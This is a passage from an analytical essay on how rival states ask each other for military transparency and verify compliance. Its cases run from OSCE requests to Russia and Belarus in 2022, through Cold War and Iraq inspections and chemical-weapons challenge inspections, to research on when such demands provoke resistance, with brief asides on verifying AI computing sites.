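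Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia had started a parallel case against Belarus, where Russian troops were arriving for a joint exercise called Union Resolve. Like Russia, Belarus disputed that the procedure applied, but it attended the meeting on 14 February. Its *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* to the OSCE (2022) listed two briefings to the Forum, a written reply to Lithuania, press tours, and an invitation to Lithuania and Latvia to observe the exercise. Belarus maintained that these steps were voluntary because the exercise was below the thresholds.

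The Baltic states wanted to know the number of troops, their main weapons and when the Russian units would go home. They were not told, but the exchange still gave them useful information. Lithuania compared the claim about thresholds with a Belarusian general's public statement that almost the whole Belarusian army would take part, and concluded that the claim was false. According to Lithuania's statement in OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Belarus's written reply also acknowledged that some Russian units were carrying out tasks outside the exercise. Lithuania asked what those tasks were and was still waiting for an answer on 16 February, eight days before Russian forces crossed into Ukraine from Belarus.

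Attending a meeting therefore did not show that a state's intentions were harmless. Belarus's cooperation was useful only because it produced specific claims that others could check, and its friendlier manner might have misled a government that gave it credit for attending. Belarus may not have known what Russia planned, so even a sincere answer from Belarus might not have settled the question.

### Did the refusal give warning?

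In May 2026 Britain's delegate told the Forum that the failure of Russia and Belarus to engage seriously had been an important early warning signal, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must cease threats and attacks against civilians and civilian infrastructure* (2026). He added that confidence-building measures cannot stop a state determined to escalate and were never meant to.

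The timing makes the claim about warning hard to sustain. On the day Ukraine sent its request, Washington said that Russia had assembled an invasion force that could strike at any moment, with more than 140,000 soldiers within reach of Ukraine, as Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE* reported. Russia had also given almost the same refusal in April 2021 and then withdrawn some of its troops. Since Russia refused to explain itself whether or not it was about to invade, another refusal was weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government already put the chance of invasion at 70%. It expects Russia to refuse 98% of the time if it plans to invade and 90% of the time if it only wants to put pressure on Ukraine. After a refusal, the estimate becomes:

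(0.7 × 0.98) ÷ (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.90) = 0.686 ÷ 0.956 ≈ 72%

The refusal does not seem to have changed the minds of the governments that doubted the American warnings, either. France's chief of defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought Russia would not invade because the cost would be too high. France had taken part in the Vienna meetings and held the European Union's presidency at the time.

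Russia's public claim that troops were going home was better evidence because outsiders could test it. Kuleba had responded by asking for "transparency and facts". Canada told the 18 February session that open-source satellite images showed more battalions moving towards Ukraine. A government that only wanted to frighten Ukraine had less reason to falsely announce a withdrawal, though it might have done so to confuse its opponents.

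The procedure did bring Ukraine some diplomatic gains, though they came too late and in the wrong form to protect it. Ukraine reported that 44 states took part in the February consultations, so most of the membership heard its evidence and could see which states were absent. Russia's denials also went on the record, where other governments could later cite them against it.

Russia could also point to Western precedents. Belarus used the same procedure in 1999 to question several states about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and according to Belarus, some of them never replied. In its 2022 statement, Belarus reviewed the uses of the mechanism since 1991 and concluded that the recent ones had brought no benefit and made tensions worse. Belarus was defending itself at the time, so its verdict deserves some caution, but examples to support it were easy to find.

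### The procedure after the invasion

The agreement's other parts have since broken down. Russia suspended visits to verify its military data in early January 2022, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In March 2023 it confirmed that it would not supply the annual data on its forces, though it said it was not renouncing the agreement. A Russian official told TASS that the Czech Republic had suspended its own obligations towards Russia, that Ukraine had stopped sending data, and that Ukraine's army might use Russian figures in the war. The last reason is easy to believe, whoever started the war, because states rarely give an enemy a list of their units during fighting.

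Zagorski (2024) described the Vienna Document as not operational. Western policy contributes to this. Graef (2025) explains that EU and NATO members rule out military inspections in Russia and Belarus, and that a lack of consensus has paralysed the Forum.

States can still ask each other questions. After incursions into NATO members' airspace in 2025, Britain asked Russia who was responsible and what the intent was. Britain was still waiting for answers in February 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026).

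In 2026 the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed replacing the exchange of old data with a shared, regularly updated picture of military activity, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026). At the OSCE's ministerial meeting in Lugano in December, Russia and Belarus said conditions were not right for discussing an update of conventional arms control, La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026) reports.

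### American questions and Chinese white papers

The United States has never had a comparable procedure to use with China, so it has asked in public. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2005, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that since no nation threatened China, "one must wonder: Why this growing investment?" Cui Tiankai, a senior Chinese diplomat, asked him from the audience whether he truly believed that China was under no threat. That September the deputy secretary of state, Robert Zoellick, called on China to explain its defence spending, intentions, doctrine and exercises openly. Congress already required the Pentagon to report on Chinese military power every year, which gave the United States a regular occasion to repeat the demand. The 2005 report estimated that China was spending two to three times its official defence budget.

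China's main reply has been a series of defence white papers. It published the first paper titled *China's National Defense* in 1998 and for some years issued a new one about every two years. The papers set out official policy, divide spending into broad categories and occasionally give details that outsiders had lacked. The 2013 paper put the army's mobile forces at 850,000 and named its 18 combined corps. In 2007 China also began reporting its military spending to the United Nations and resumed its reports to the UN's register of arms transfers. Michael Kiselycznyk and Phillip Saunders compared defence white papers across the region in *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency* (2010) and found that China's had gradually become more informative. The papers still gave few totals for particular weapons and little about what China planned to buy.

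Chinese officials and scholars defend this by arguing that a strong state deters attack by showing its forces, while a weaker state that did the same would show a stronger one what to destroy. In their view, the weaker state should therefore be open about its intentions first and reveal its capabilities later, as trust grows and the gap closes. China's nuclear policy is the clearest example. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but it does not publish how many it has. The arms control scholar Li Bin has explained that uncertainty about a small force makes it harder for an attacker to be sure of destroying it.

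The argument is sound within limits, and British ministers reasoned similarly when they hid how poorly armed Britain was in 1932. However, accepting it would require the stronger state to rely on statements of intention, which it cannot check and which a later leadership could drop. The American view is that capabilities last longer than promises, so figures should come first. Each government therefore has a reasonable case for wanting the other to move first.

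China's case for secrecy also weakens as its forces grow, because a larger force depends less on it to survive. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. Chinese planners may answer that American missile defences and conventional weapons have improved too.

The gap between China's announced military budget and the Pentagon's estimate of its spending has narrowed. In its 2024 report the Pentagon estimated that China spent 40 to 90% more than it announced, compared with the 100 to 200% implied in 2005. The official budget may now cover more, but the Pentagon may also have changed how it counts, so the narrowing cannot all be credited to China's disclosures.

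Washington learned of the developments that most concerned it through means other than requests for explanation. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, and its foreign ministry took 12 days to confirm the test. In 2021 American researchers found large fields of new missile silos by studying commercial satellite images. China first flew its J-20 stealth fighter in January 2011, while the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, was visiting. Gates had the impression that the civilian leaders he was meeting had not known about the flight. If he was right, President Hu Jintao could not have answered a question about it accurately that morning.

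### What the askers had in common

Britain, Ukraine and the United States each asked how large the buildup was and what it was for. They learned most of what they knew about its size from their own officers, satellites and allies, or as time passed. They received general assurances about its purpose, or none at all. The German answer of 1909 came closest to succeeding because it included a number and a date, but it failed because Britain had no way to check it before deciding how many ships to order.

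In practice, the state being questioned also decided whether the request was legitimate. Russia did this by applying a threshold from one chapter to another. China had never agreed to answer such requests, so it could reject them more easily. Both regarded the requests as accusations, which was partly right, and a requesting state that had already made up its mind gave them an easy excuse not to answer.

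Three cases are too few to show how often requests work, and these three are famous because they went badly or dragged on for years. A request that a neighbour answered satisfactorily within two days would have left little trace in the newspapers. All three cases also involve large states that could refuse with little consequence, and they provide almost no evidence about small or friendly states.

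Past requests suggest how to write better ones. Asking Belarus for the date on which Russian units would leave was more useful than asking Russia to dispel concerns, because other states could check whether the units left on that date. A new procedure would also need to state whether any numerical threshold limits the right to ask. This would matter for Miotto's proposal, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, to build confidence measures for military AI on the Vienna Document, because a threshold of 9,000 troops is much easier to define than an unusual amount of computing.

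## What have inspections between rivals achieved?

Inspectors can check an answer that the asking government would otherwise have to take on trust. But a state exposes more by admitting inspectors than by only sending a reply, so rivals have argued at length about how many inspectors to let in and what they may look at.

### Three inspections or seven, 1958–1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent almost five years negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could detect most underground explosions but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva concluded that 170 control posts would detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) says the experts did not make clear who would staff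 the posts or who would decide whether a suspicious tremor called for an inspection.

The number of inspections Washington considered necessary fell steeply over the next few years. In June 1959 American officials discussed 100 a year, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission doubted that even this was enough. By the early 1960s the usual figure was 20, based on a plan to sample 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later treated 8 to 10 as enough to deter cheating. It asked for seven in 1963, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or five if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work. Moscow offered three in August 1960, according to Time, then none in November 1961, and two or three at the end of 1962.

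A misunderstanding made it harder to agree on the number of inspections. In 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean held two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side believed Dean had offered two to four inspections, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes how Khrushchev then wrote to Kennedy to accept an offer that Kennedy denied making.

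The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. In a joint letter of April 1963, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, complained that Moscow wanted to fix the number of inspections and leave the procedures until later. They thought a number meant little until both sides knew how an inspection would work. In July, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of any inspections. The treaty that the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

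Some arithmetic shows what the four disputed inspections might have been worth. Suppose that 100 tremors a year remained unidentified, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose seven to investigate at random. The chance of investigating at least one of the tests would be:

1 − (93/100 × 92/99 × 91/98 × 90/97 × 89/96) ≈ 31%

Each fraction is the chance that one more test escapes, given that the earlier ones did. With three inspections the chance falls to 14%. But the result also depends on how many tremors there are to choose from:

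| Unidentified tremors a year, including five secret tests | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 31% | 68% |
| 30 | 43% | 76% | over 99% |

The figure of 30 is invented, but the US Air Force office that tracked foreign tests really did overestimate the number of small Soviet earthquakes, by what Burr and Montford call a significant factor. Soviet negotiators correctly challenged the numbers at the time, but the office kept its work so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake. In the example, correcting the count improves detection more than raising the quota from three to seven does. Real inspectors would also have picked the most suspicious tremors, so their chances would have been better than the table shows.

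The physics of detecting nuclear tests was sound, but it could not determine how high the chance of detection had to be. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that judging whether a rival is cooperating is a political problem in its own right. As Daley explains her position, technical evidence limits what a government can reasonably claim, because instruments have known detection limits and evasion is difficult and risky, but politicians decide how much risk to accept within those limits. For example, a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a suitable cavity would be easy to find or dig, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the work and the consequences of being caught.

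Gallagher gives two reasons why such negotiations fail. First, rivals who inspect each other as adversaries are tempted to use the arrangement to cheat or spy. Second, opponents of arms control make the real difficulties of verification worse in order to block an agreement. Both applied in 1963. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to preserve their lead in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev later wrote that if Moscow had admitted inspectors, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". An older disagreement lay behind this. According to SIPRI, Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while the Soviet government regarded verification without disarmament as little better than espionage.

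People could use Gallagher's argument to dismiss every technical doubt as politics, but some of the doubts about small underground tests were well founded. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, took a sensible view of them, accepting that the Soviet Union might cheat under a treaty but judging that the United States would be in more danger without one.

### Inspections without a right of refusal

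In September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted automatic inspections of its conventional forces deep inside its territory for the first time, as the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power the previous year and wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. Thirty-five states adopted the inspection rules as part of the *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) of the CSCE, which later became the OSCE.

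A state that doubted whether another was reporting its exercises honestly could name an area and ask to inspect it. The other state had to agree within 24 hours and let inspectors in within 36 hours of the request. The inspecting state gave its reasons, but the other state could not delay the visit by disputing them. It therefore could not hold off inspectors with the kind of argument about thresholds that Russia later used against Ukraine's requests for explanation.

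In return, the agreement kept inspections small and rare. Teams of up to four inspectors could stay for 48 hours and use their own maps, cameras and binoculars. They could survey the area from the ground or the air, but the host could keep them out of sensitive sites, military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

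The United States first used its right of inspection in the Soviet Union in 1987. The Soviet Union had announced an exercise near Minsk with 15,000 men, too few to require it to invite observers. American intelligence noticed parts of a tank division and a motorised rifle division and suspected a larger force. The Soviet authorities agreed to the inspection request almost at once, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency* records that all the participating states carried out only five such inspections in total that year.

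Four inspectors with binoculars can estimate how many tanks are in a forest, but they can't tell why the tanks are there. Ukraine's inspectors had the same problem in Russia in 2014, under later rules based on the Stockholm Document.

### Living outside the factory, 1988–2001

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors first checked the numbers each country had declared. By the end of August 1988, American teams were due to have visited 133 Soviet sites and Soviet teams 26 American ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors*. The Soviet Union had to eliminate 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination, the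 Federation of American Scientists reports.

The treaty also let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The American team went to Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, because the plant there had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. Inspectors had to check that no SS-20 left the plant hidden inside a slightly larger SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). Soviet inspectors watched a Hercules plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that thirty Americans were stationed at Votkinsk and that the arrangement lasted 13 years.

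The inspectors stayed outside the factory, patrolling its perimeter and watching its gates, where they could measure any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. Up to eight times a year, they could have a missile canister opened and look inside. They also had an X-ray machine that showed an agreed part of a missile without revealing the rest of its design. But in March 1990, while the two governments were still arguing about how the machine should operate, the Soviet side sent some missiles out of the gate without X-rays. The inspectors never saw how the plant made its missiles or what its engineers were designing next, and they did not need to, because the treaty only required them to establish that no SS-20 was leaving.

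This worked because a missile is large and has to leave the factory through a gate, whereas a trained AI model can be sent out of a data centre over a network.

American officials were also less keen on inspection once it applied to them. They first demanded the right to visit any suspected site at any time. When it looked as if Moscow might accept, intelligence agencies and defence companies objected to having Soviet inspectors in American plants, and in August 1987 Washington dropped the demand. The final treaty gave inspectors access only to listed sites.

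The weakness of relying on a list became clear in 1990, when East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have SS-23 missiles, which the treaty banned the superpowers from having. Moscow had supplied the missiles but had not mentioned them in the negotiations. Inspectors had not discovered them and had no right under the treaty to search those countries' own bases. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it relied on its own intelligence.

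The treaty's inspectors confirmed that both states had carried out a decision their leaders had already made, which is a smaller achievement than persuading a reluctant rival to disarm. The inspections were still valuable because destroying 1,846 missiles in front of foreign witnesses was a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes.

### Paying to see a tunnel: Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 American newspapers reported that satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountain at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze the reactor and the plutonium plant at Yongbyon, and American intelligence agencies suspected that it was building replacements underground. When the United States asked to inspect the site, North Korea denied the accusation and at one point demanded $300 million for a visit. It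 had refused international inspectors access to two other sites in 1993.

In March 1999 the two governments agreed that North Korea would admit American teams to the site more than once and that the United States would take a step to improve relations. Washington denied that it was paying for access, but it promised 100,000 tonnes of food for a farming project and gave several hundred thousand tonnes more through the World Food Programme. Critics said the United States had rewarded North Korea for digging a hole, and that North Korea might now dig others.

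An American team spent several days at the site in May 1999 and found an unfinished, almost empty network of tunnels. The US government reported that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, and that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor. It could not determine what the tunnels were for and did not rule out some other nuclear use. A second team returned in May 2000 and found that nothing had changed.

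The visits disproved a specific suspicion that could have ended the 1994 agreement. They revealed much less about North Korea's nuclear ambitions as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst had put the chance of a hidden nuclear plant at 40%, and thought that if one existed, there was an even chance that it was at Kumchang-ri. After the team found empty tunnels, the analyst's estimate should have been:

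(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 25%

The remaining doubt was justified. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of having a secret programme to enrich uranium, which would let it make a bomb without a reactor. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon.

At Kumchang-ri, nine months passed between the newspaper reports and the first visit. The delay probably mattered little there, because satellites were monitoring the site and nobody could have removed a half-built reactor without leaving traces. The same delay would do far more harm at a computing site, where the evidence is easier to move.

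### Iraq disarmed and was not believed, 1991–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from UNSCOM, a special commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to verify this. Iraq had lost the war and was under sanctions, so the inspectors had far wider powers than a state would grant an equal. They supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions.

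Iraq also hid part of its arsenal at first. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, without inspectors and with few reliable records. This also destroyed the best evidence that the weapons were gone. Until July 1995 Iraq denied having made biological weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large collection of documents before he could reveal what was in them. Each new admission brought the inspectors closer to the truth but also showed that Iraq had lied to them.

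Inspectors were never able to fully reconcile Iraq's weapons declarations with the evidence. In 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi air force document on chemical bombs, but her Iraqi escorts took it from her. When Iraq finally supplied it in late 2002, it indicated that the air force had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs in the war with Iran. Iraq had declared using 19,500. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in January 2003 that he had to assume the other 6,500 were unaccounted for. The discrepancy did not mean that these bombs existed, but Iraq could not rule it out.

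After the American-led invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found only scattered old munitions. Its 2004 report, known as the Duelfer report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The report also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to resume some of the programmes once sanctions ended, and that he wanted Iraq to appear strong because he feared Iran. By this account, proof of disarmament that would satisfy Washington would also have shown Tehran that Iraq was weak.

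Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraq's leaders were trying to decide how much of their past cheating to admit, rather than being deliberately ambiguous. Her account draws on captured Iraqi records and interviews with Iraqis who took part. Admitting everything might bring more punishment, but admitting only part would prolong suspicion. Saddam also had trouble controlling his officials. Some kept documents or hid past activities to protect themselves, even after he had ordered them to cooperate, and many were afraid to report bad news.

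Both accounts could contain some truth, since Saddam may have worried about Iran without designing his policy around it. Braut-Hegghammer's account explains more of the everyday obstruction, which often involved matters that could not have deterred anyone. It also helps to explain a recording that the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, played to the Security Council in February 2003. In it, an Iraqi officer ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Powell presented this as concealment, but Iraq could also have given the order because it was anxious to comply. Researchers who later studied captured records for the American military thought the officers might have been clearing out leftovers from old programmes so that inspectors would find nothing forbidden.

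Some of Iraq's obstruction protected secrets unrelated to banned weapons, as the transparency-security trade-off would predict. Saddam feared assassination, and inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and the offices of his security services. In December 1998, just after the inspectors left, American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the services. Iraq also had little reason to expect a reward for telling the truth. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright indicated that sanctions would probably remain as long as Saddam stayed in power, and a 1998 law made his removal official American policy.

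Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites in under four months. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them. The head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, wanted several more months, but the invasion began on 20 March 2003.

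As NDU Press (2018) observes in a review of a book on weapons inspections, inspectors report what they find, while governments make the final judgement about compliance. A government that began with a strong suspicion would have needed very persuasive inspections to change its mind. Suppose it was 90% sure that Iraq had hidden weapons and thought inspectors would miss them half the time. After an empty search, it would still be:

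(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 82%

sure. If it thought inspectors would miss hidden weapons only 10% of the time, its estimate would fall to 47%. The inspectors were largely right about Iraq, but by 2003 the American and British governments had little confidence that an honest search could find what a practised liar had hidden. A state that destroys weapons in secret should therefore expect to pay for it later. If it means to rely on its own disarmament as proof, it needs to keep the records and let somebody watch.

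### The challenge inspections that nobody requests

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention entered into force, and at least 2024.

An inspected state may get 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive at the border. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, during which the two sides may negotiate over the site's perimeter. A violator could therefore have five days before inspectors enter. However, within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the state must start recording vehicles that leave the site, so moving a stock of shells would be risky. The team has 84 hours inside the site unless the host agrees to more.

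The managed access rules list ways for the inspected state to protect its secrets. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to testing whether relevant chemicals are present, so that inspectors learn nothing else about a company's product. It may also let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. Britain tested such methods at its own military sites before the convention was complete.

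Most of these protections do little to hinder chemical weapons inspectors, because nerve agent leaves traces on pipes and in soil whether the computers are on or off. At a data centre, the computers contain most of the evidence, so an operator that logged them off would leave inspectors with little to examine except the hardware.

Deterrence can't be the whole reason nobody has requested a challenge inspection. Libya joined the convention in 2004 and kept a stock of mustard shells hidden until a new government declared it in 2011. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, later held its air force responsible for chemical attacks. Neither country faced a challenge inspection. The threat of one may still deter some other states from cheating, as some supporters of the convention think, but successful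 deterrence would leave no evidence.

A government may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. It would have to reveal some of the intelligence behind its suspicion, and if the violator had five days to clean up, the inspectors' report might appear to clear the violator. The longer nobody uses the procedure, the more serious an accusation it is to request an inspection, which gives governments another reason to hesitate. The accused state or a friend could also retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. The United States made its own reluctance explicit in the 1998 law that put the convention into effect, which allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, and any other member could copy the American one.

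Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer a different explanation, that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. This fits Syria, which Russia protected. However, Russia could not have blocked a challenge inspection alone, because that takes the votes of three-quarters of the Executive Council. A patron can do more to prevent punishment afterwards, for instance by vetoing it in the Security Council, and a government that expects the violator to go unpunished may decide that requesting an inspection isn't worth the trouble.

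States have also had easier options than a formal challenge. In 2013 the Executive Council gave inspectors special powers to visit suspected sites in Syria, which made a challenge less necessary there. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to test samples on British soil and did not ask to inspect a laboratory in Russia. These alternatives probably explain better than deterrence why no state made a challenge in these two cases. They do not explain Libya, where other governments may not have known about the hidden shells. An unused right to challenge may still influence behaviour, but after a quarter of a century nobody knows how well it would work against a state determined to hide something.

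### Who inspects whom

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database of arms control compliance provisions collected by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time and an international institution does the inspecting 4.9% of the time. The institutional share rises to 47.4% in treaties with many members. Two governments can arrange visits between themselves, but this becomes unmanageable with a hundred members. An accused state may also find it harder to dismiss an institution's findings as a rival's propaganda.

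Institutions that carry out inspections use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data from a site, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. Two-party treaties rely more on national technical means, such as each state's own satellites and sensors. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with these systems, and all seven bans on concealment, come from two-party treaties. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would therefore have more precedents for mutual visits and protected satellites than for the permanent sensor network that some proposals for AI inspectorates rely on.

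Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used 31 agreements from the same database to test whether states verify the most dangerous weapons most strictly. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.69, followed by the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, although the weapons it covers could kill enormous numbers of people. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the politics of each negotiation. Washington and Moscow agreed to strict inspections because each had the motive and the strength to insist on them.

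These scores depend partly on weights that the researchers chose, which readers can change in an online tool. The scores also reflect the written terms of agreements, so a right to inspect can raise a score even if nobody ever uses it.

A more serious limitation is that the database covers only treaties that states concluded, so it omits demands that failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states insisted on intrusive inspections in 40 negotiations and reached a treaty in four, and that they relied on satellites in another 10 and reached a treaty in eight. A third of the 12 treaties would include intrusive inspections, but a list of those treaties would not show that insisting on such inspections had failed 90% of the time, compared with 20% for relying on satellites. Such a list would also omit the seven yearly inspections that Kennedy wanted, because the treaty he signed in 1963 provided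 for none.

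## When does a demand for transparency become a provocation?

An insulting demand for transparency can provoke even an innocent state into refusing to answer. The asking government then loses the explanation that a polite demand might have produced. It also learns less from the refusal, because an innocent state that refuses out of anger looks much like a guilty one.

### Pressure, accusation and provocation

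A provocation is an act that makes its target angrier or more determined to resist or retaliate, whether or not anyone intended that result. In *On Provocation* (2017), Todd Hall ties the idea to outrage, which leaders or citizens feel when they see an act as a deliberate and wrongful challenge to their values or goals. His main case is the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Bismarck edited the report of a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador so that it read like an insult, and France declared war. In *Coercion and Provocation* (2021), Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang instead say provocation occurs when a threat or the use of force increases the target's resolve, meaning its determination to stand firm.

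Hyun-Binn Cho's dissertation, *Tying The Adversary's Hands* (2018), examines how provocation can lead to a war that neither side wanted. In Fearon's theory, leaders tie their own hands by making public commitments. Cho's title refers to the reverse, in which one state's words or military moves leave the other state's leader less room to back down. Cho used Chinese sources to study this in the Sino-Indian War of 1962 and the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969.

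A government that is curious about a rival's computing site could turn that curiosity into a request, an accusation, coercion or reassurance. "What is the building for?" is a request. "Admit that it is a weapons laboratory" is an accusation, which claims that the rival has done wrong, with or without a threat. "Open it by Friday or we will cut off your chip supply" is coercion, which uses threatened or actual harm to change what the rival does. Reassurance tries to reduce the rival's fear. Whether any of these is a provocation depends on how the rival reacts.

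Dafoe and colleagues explain how a threat can backfire against a target that weighs the consequences carefully. The threat increases the harm from resisting, but also the harm from giving in, because others may conclude that the target yields under pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would lose 5 in exposed secrets by answering a question and 3 in added suspicion by refusing. It refuses. If the asker threatens sanctions that would do another 4 in harm, the rival would lose 7 by refusing, so it answers. But if the threat is public and the rival's leaders would also lose 6 in reputation by yielding, answering would bring the total loss to 11, so the rival has a stronger reason to refuse than it had before the threat. If the threat is private and the leaders would lose only 1 in reputation, the total loss from answering would be 6, so the rival answers.

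### When does pressure raise resolve?

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang tested the idea in February 2016 on 1,761 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone read about a tense dispute with China over the American right to conduct military operations in the East China Sea, in one of five versions assigned at random. In one version, nothing else happened. In another, China shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. In a third, a Chinese plane flew dangerously close to an American one and collided with it, killing the American pilot. In a fourth, the same manoeuvres ended in a near miss. In the last, an American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm.

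With no incident, 40% of respondents supported using military force to back the American claim. After the shooting, 64% did. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42% to 58%. But people can also infer something about an attacker's intentions from a shooting, so respondents might have become more determined for reasons other than anger or honour. The collision is a cleaner test because only chance separated it from the near miss. People in those two groups judged China's military intentions similarly, yet support for force was 58% after the collision and 46% after the near miss. The pilot's death in the storm had no detectable effect, which suggests that people were reacting to harm inflicted by an opponent and not to the loss alone.

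Of these scenarios, the near miss is probably the closest to a diplomatic demand for information, because neither kills anyone. Support for force was only six points higher in that group than in the group with no incident, and with roughly 350 people in each, chance could explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that provocation exists, but it does not show that a diplomatic demand can cause it.

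A demand for transparency might provoke a state by triggering psychological reactance, the urge to reassert one's freedom when someone tries to take a choice away. In survey experiments reported in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023), Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman found that people were more inclined to resist a threat than to resist similar costs when nobody was trying to coerce them. A state pressured to accept an inspection might therefore refuse it, even if it would have accepted the same inspection had the idea been its own.

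Leaders can also limit their own options by complaining publicly about a request. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment to study public opinion in China, and found that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. If Beijing denounced an American request as an insult, it would find it harder to answer a week later, even if the answer was harmless.

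These studies surveyed ordinary citizens, not officials, but they suggest that pressure is most likely to raise the target's resolve when it sees the pressure as deliberate and when complying would look like submission.

### What makes a request easier to accept

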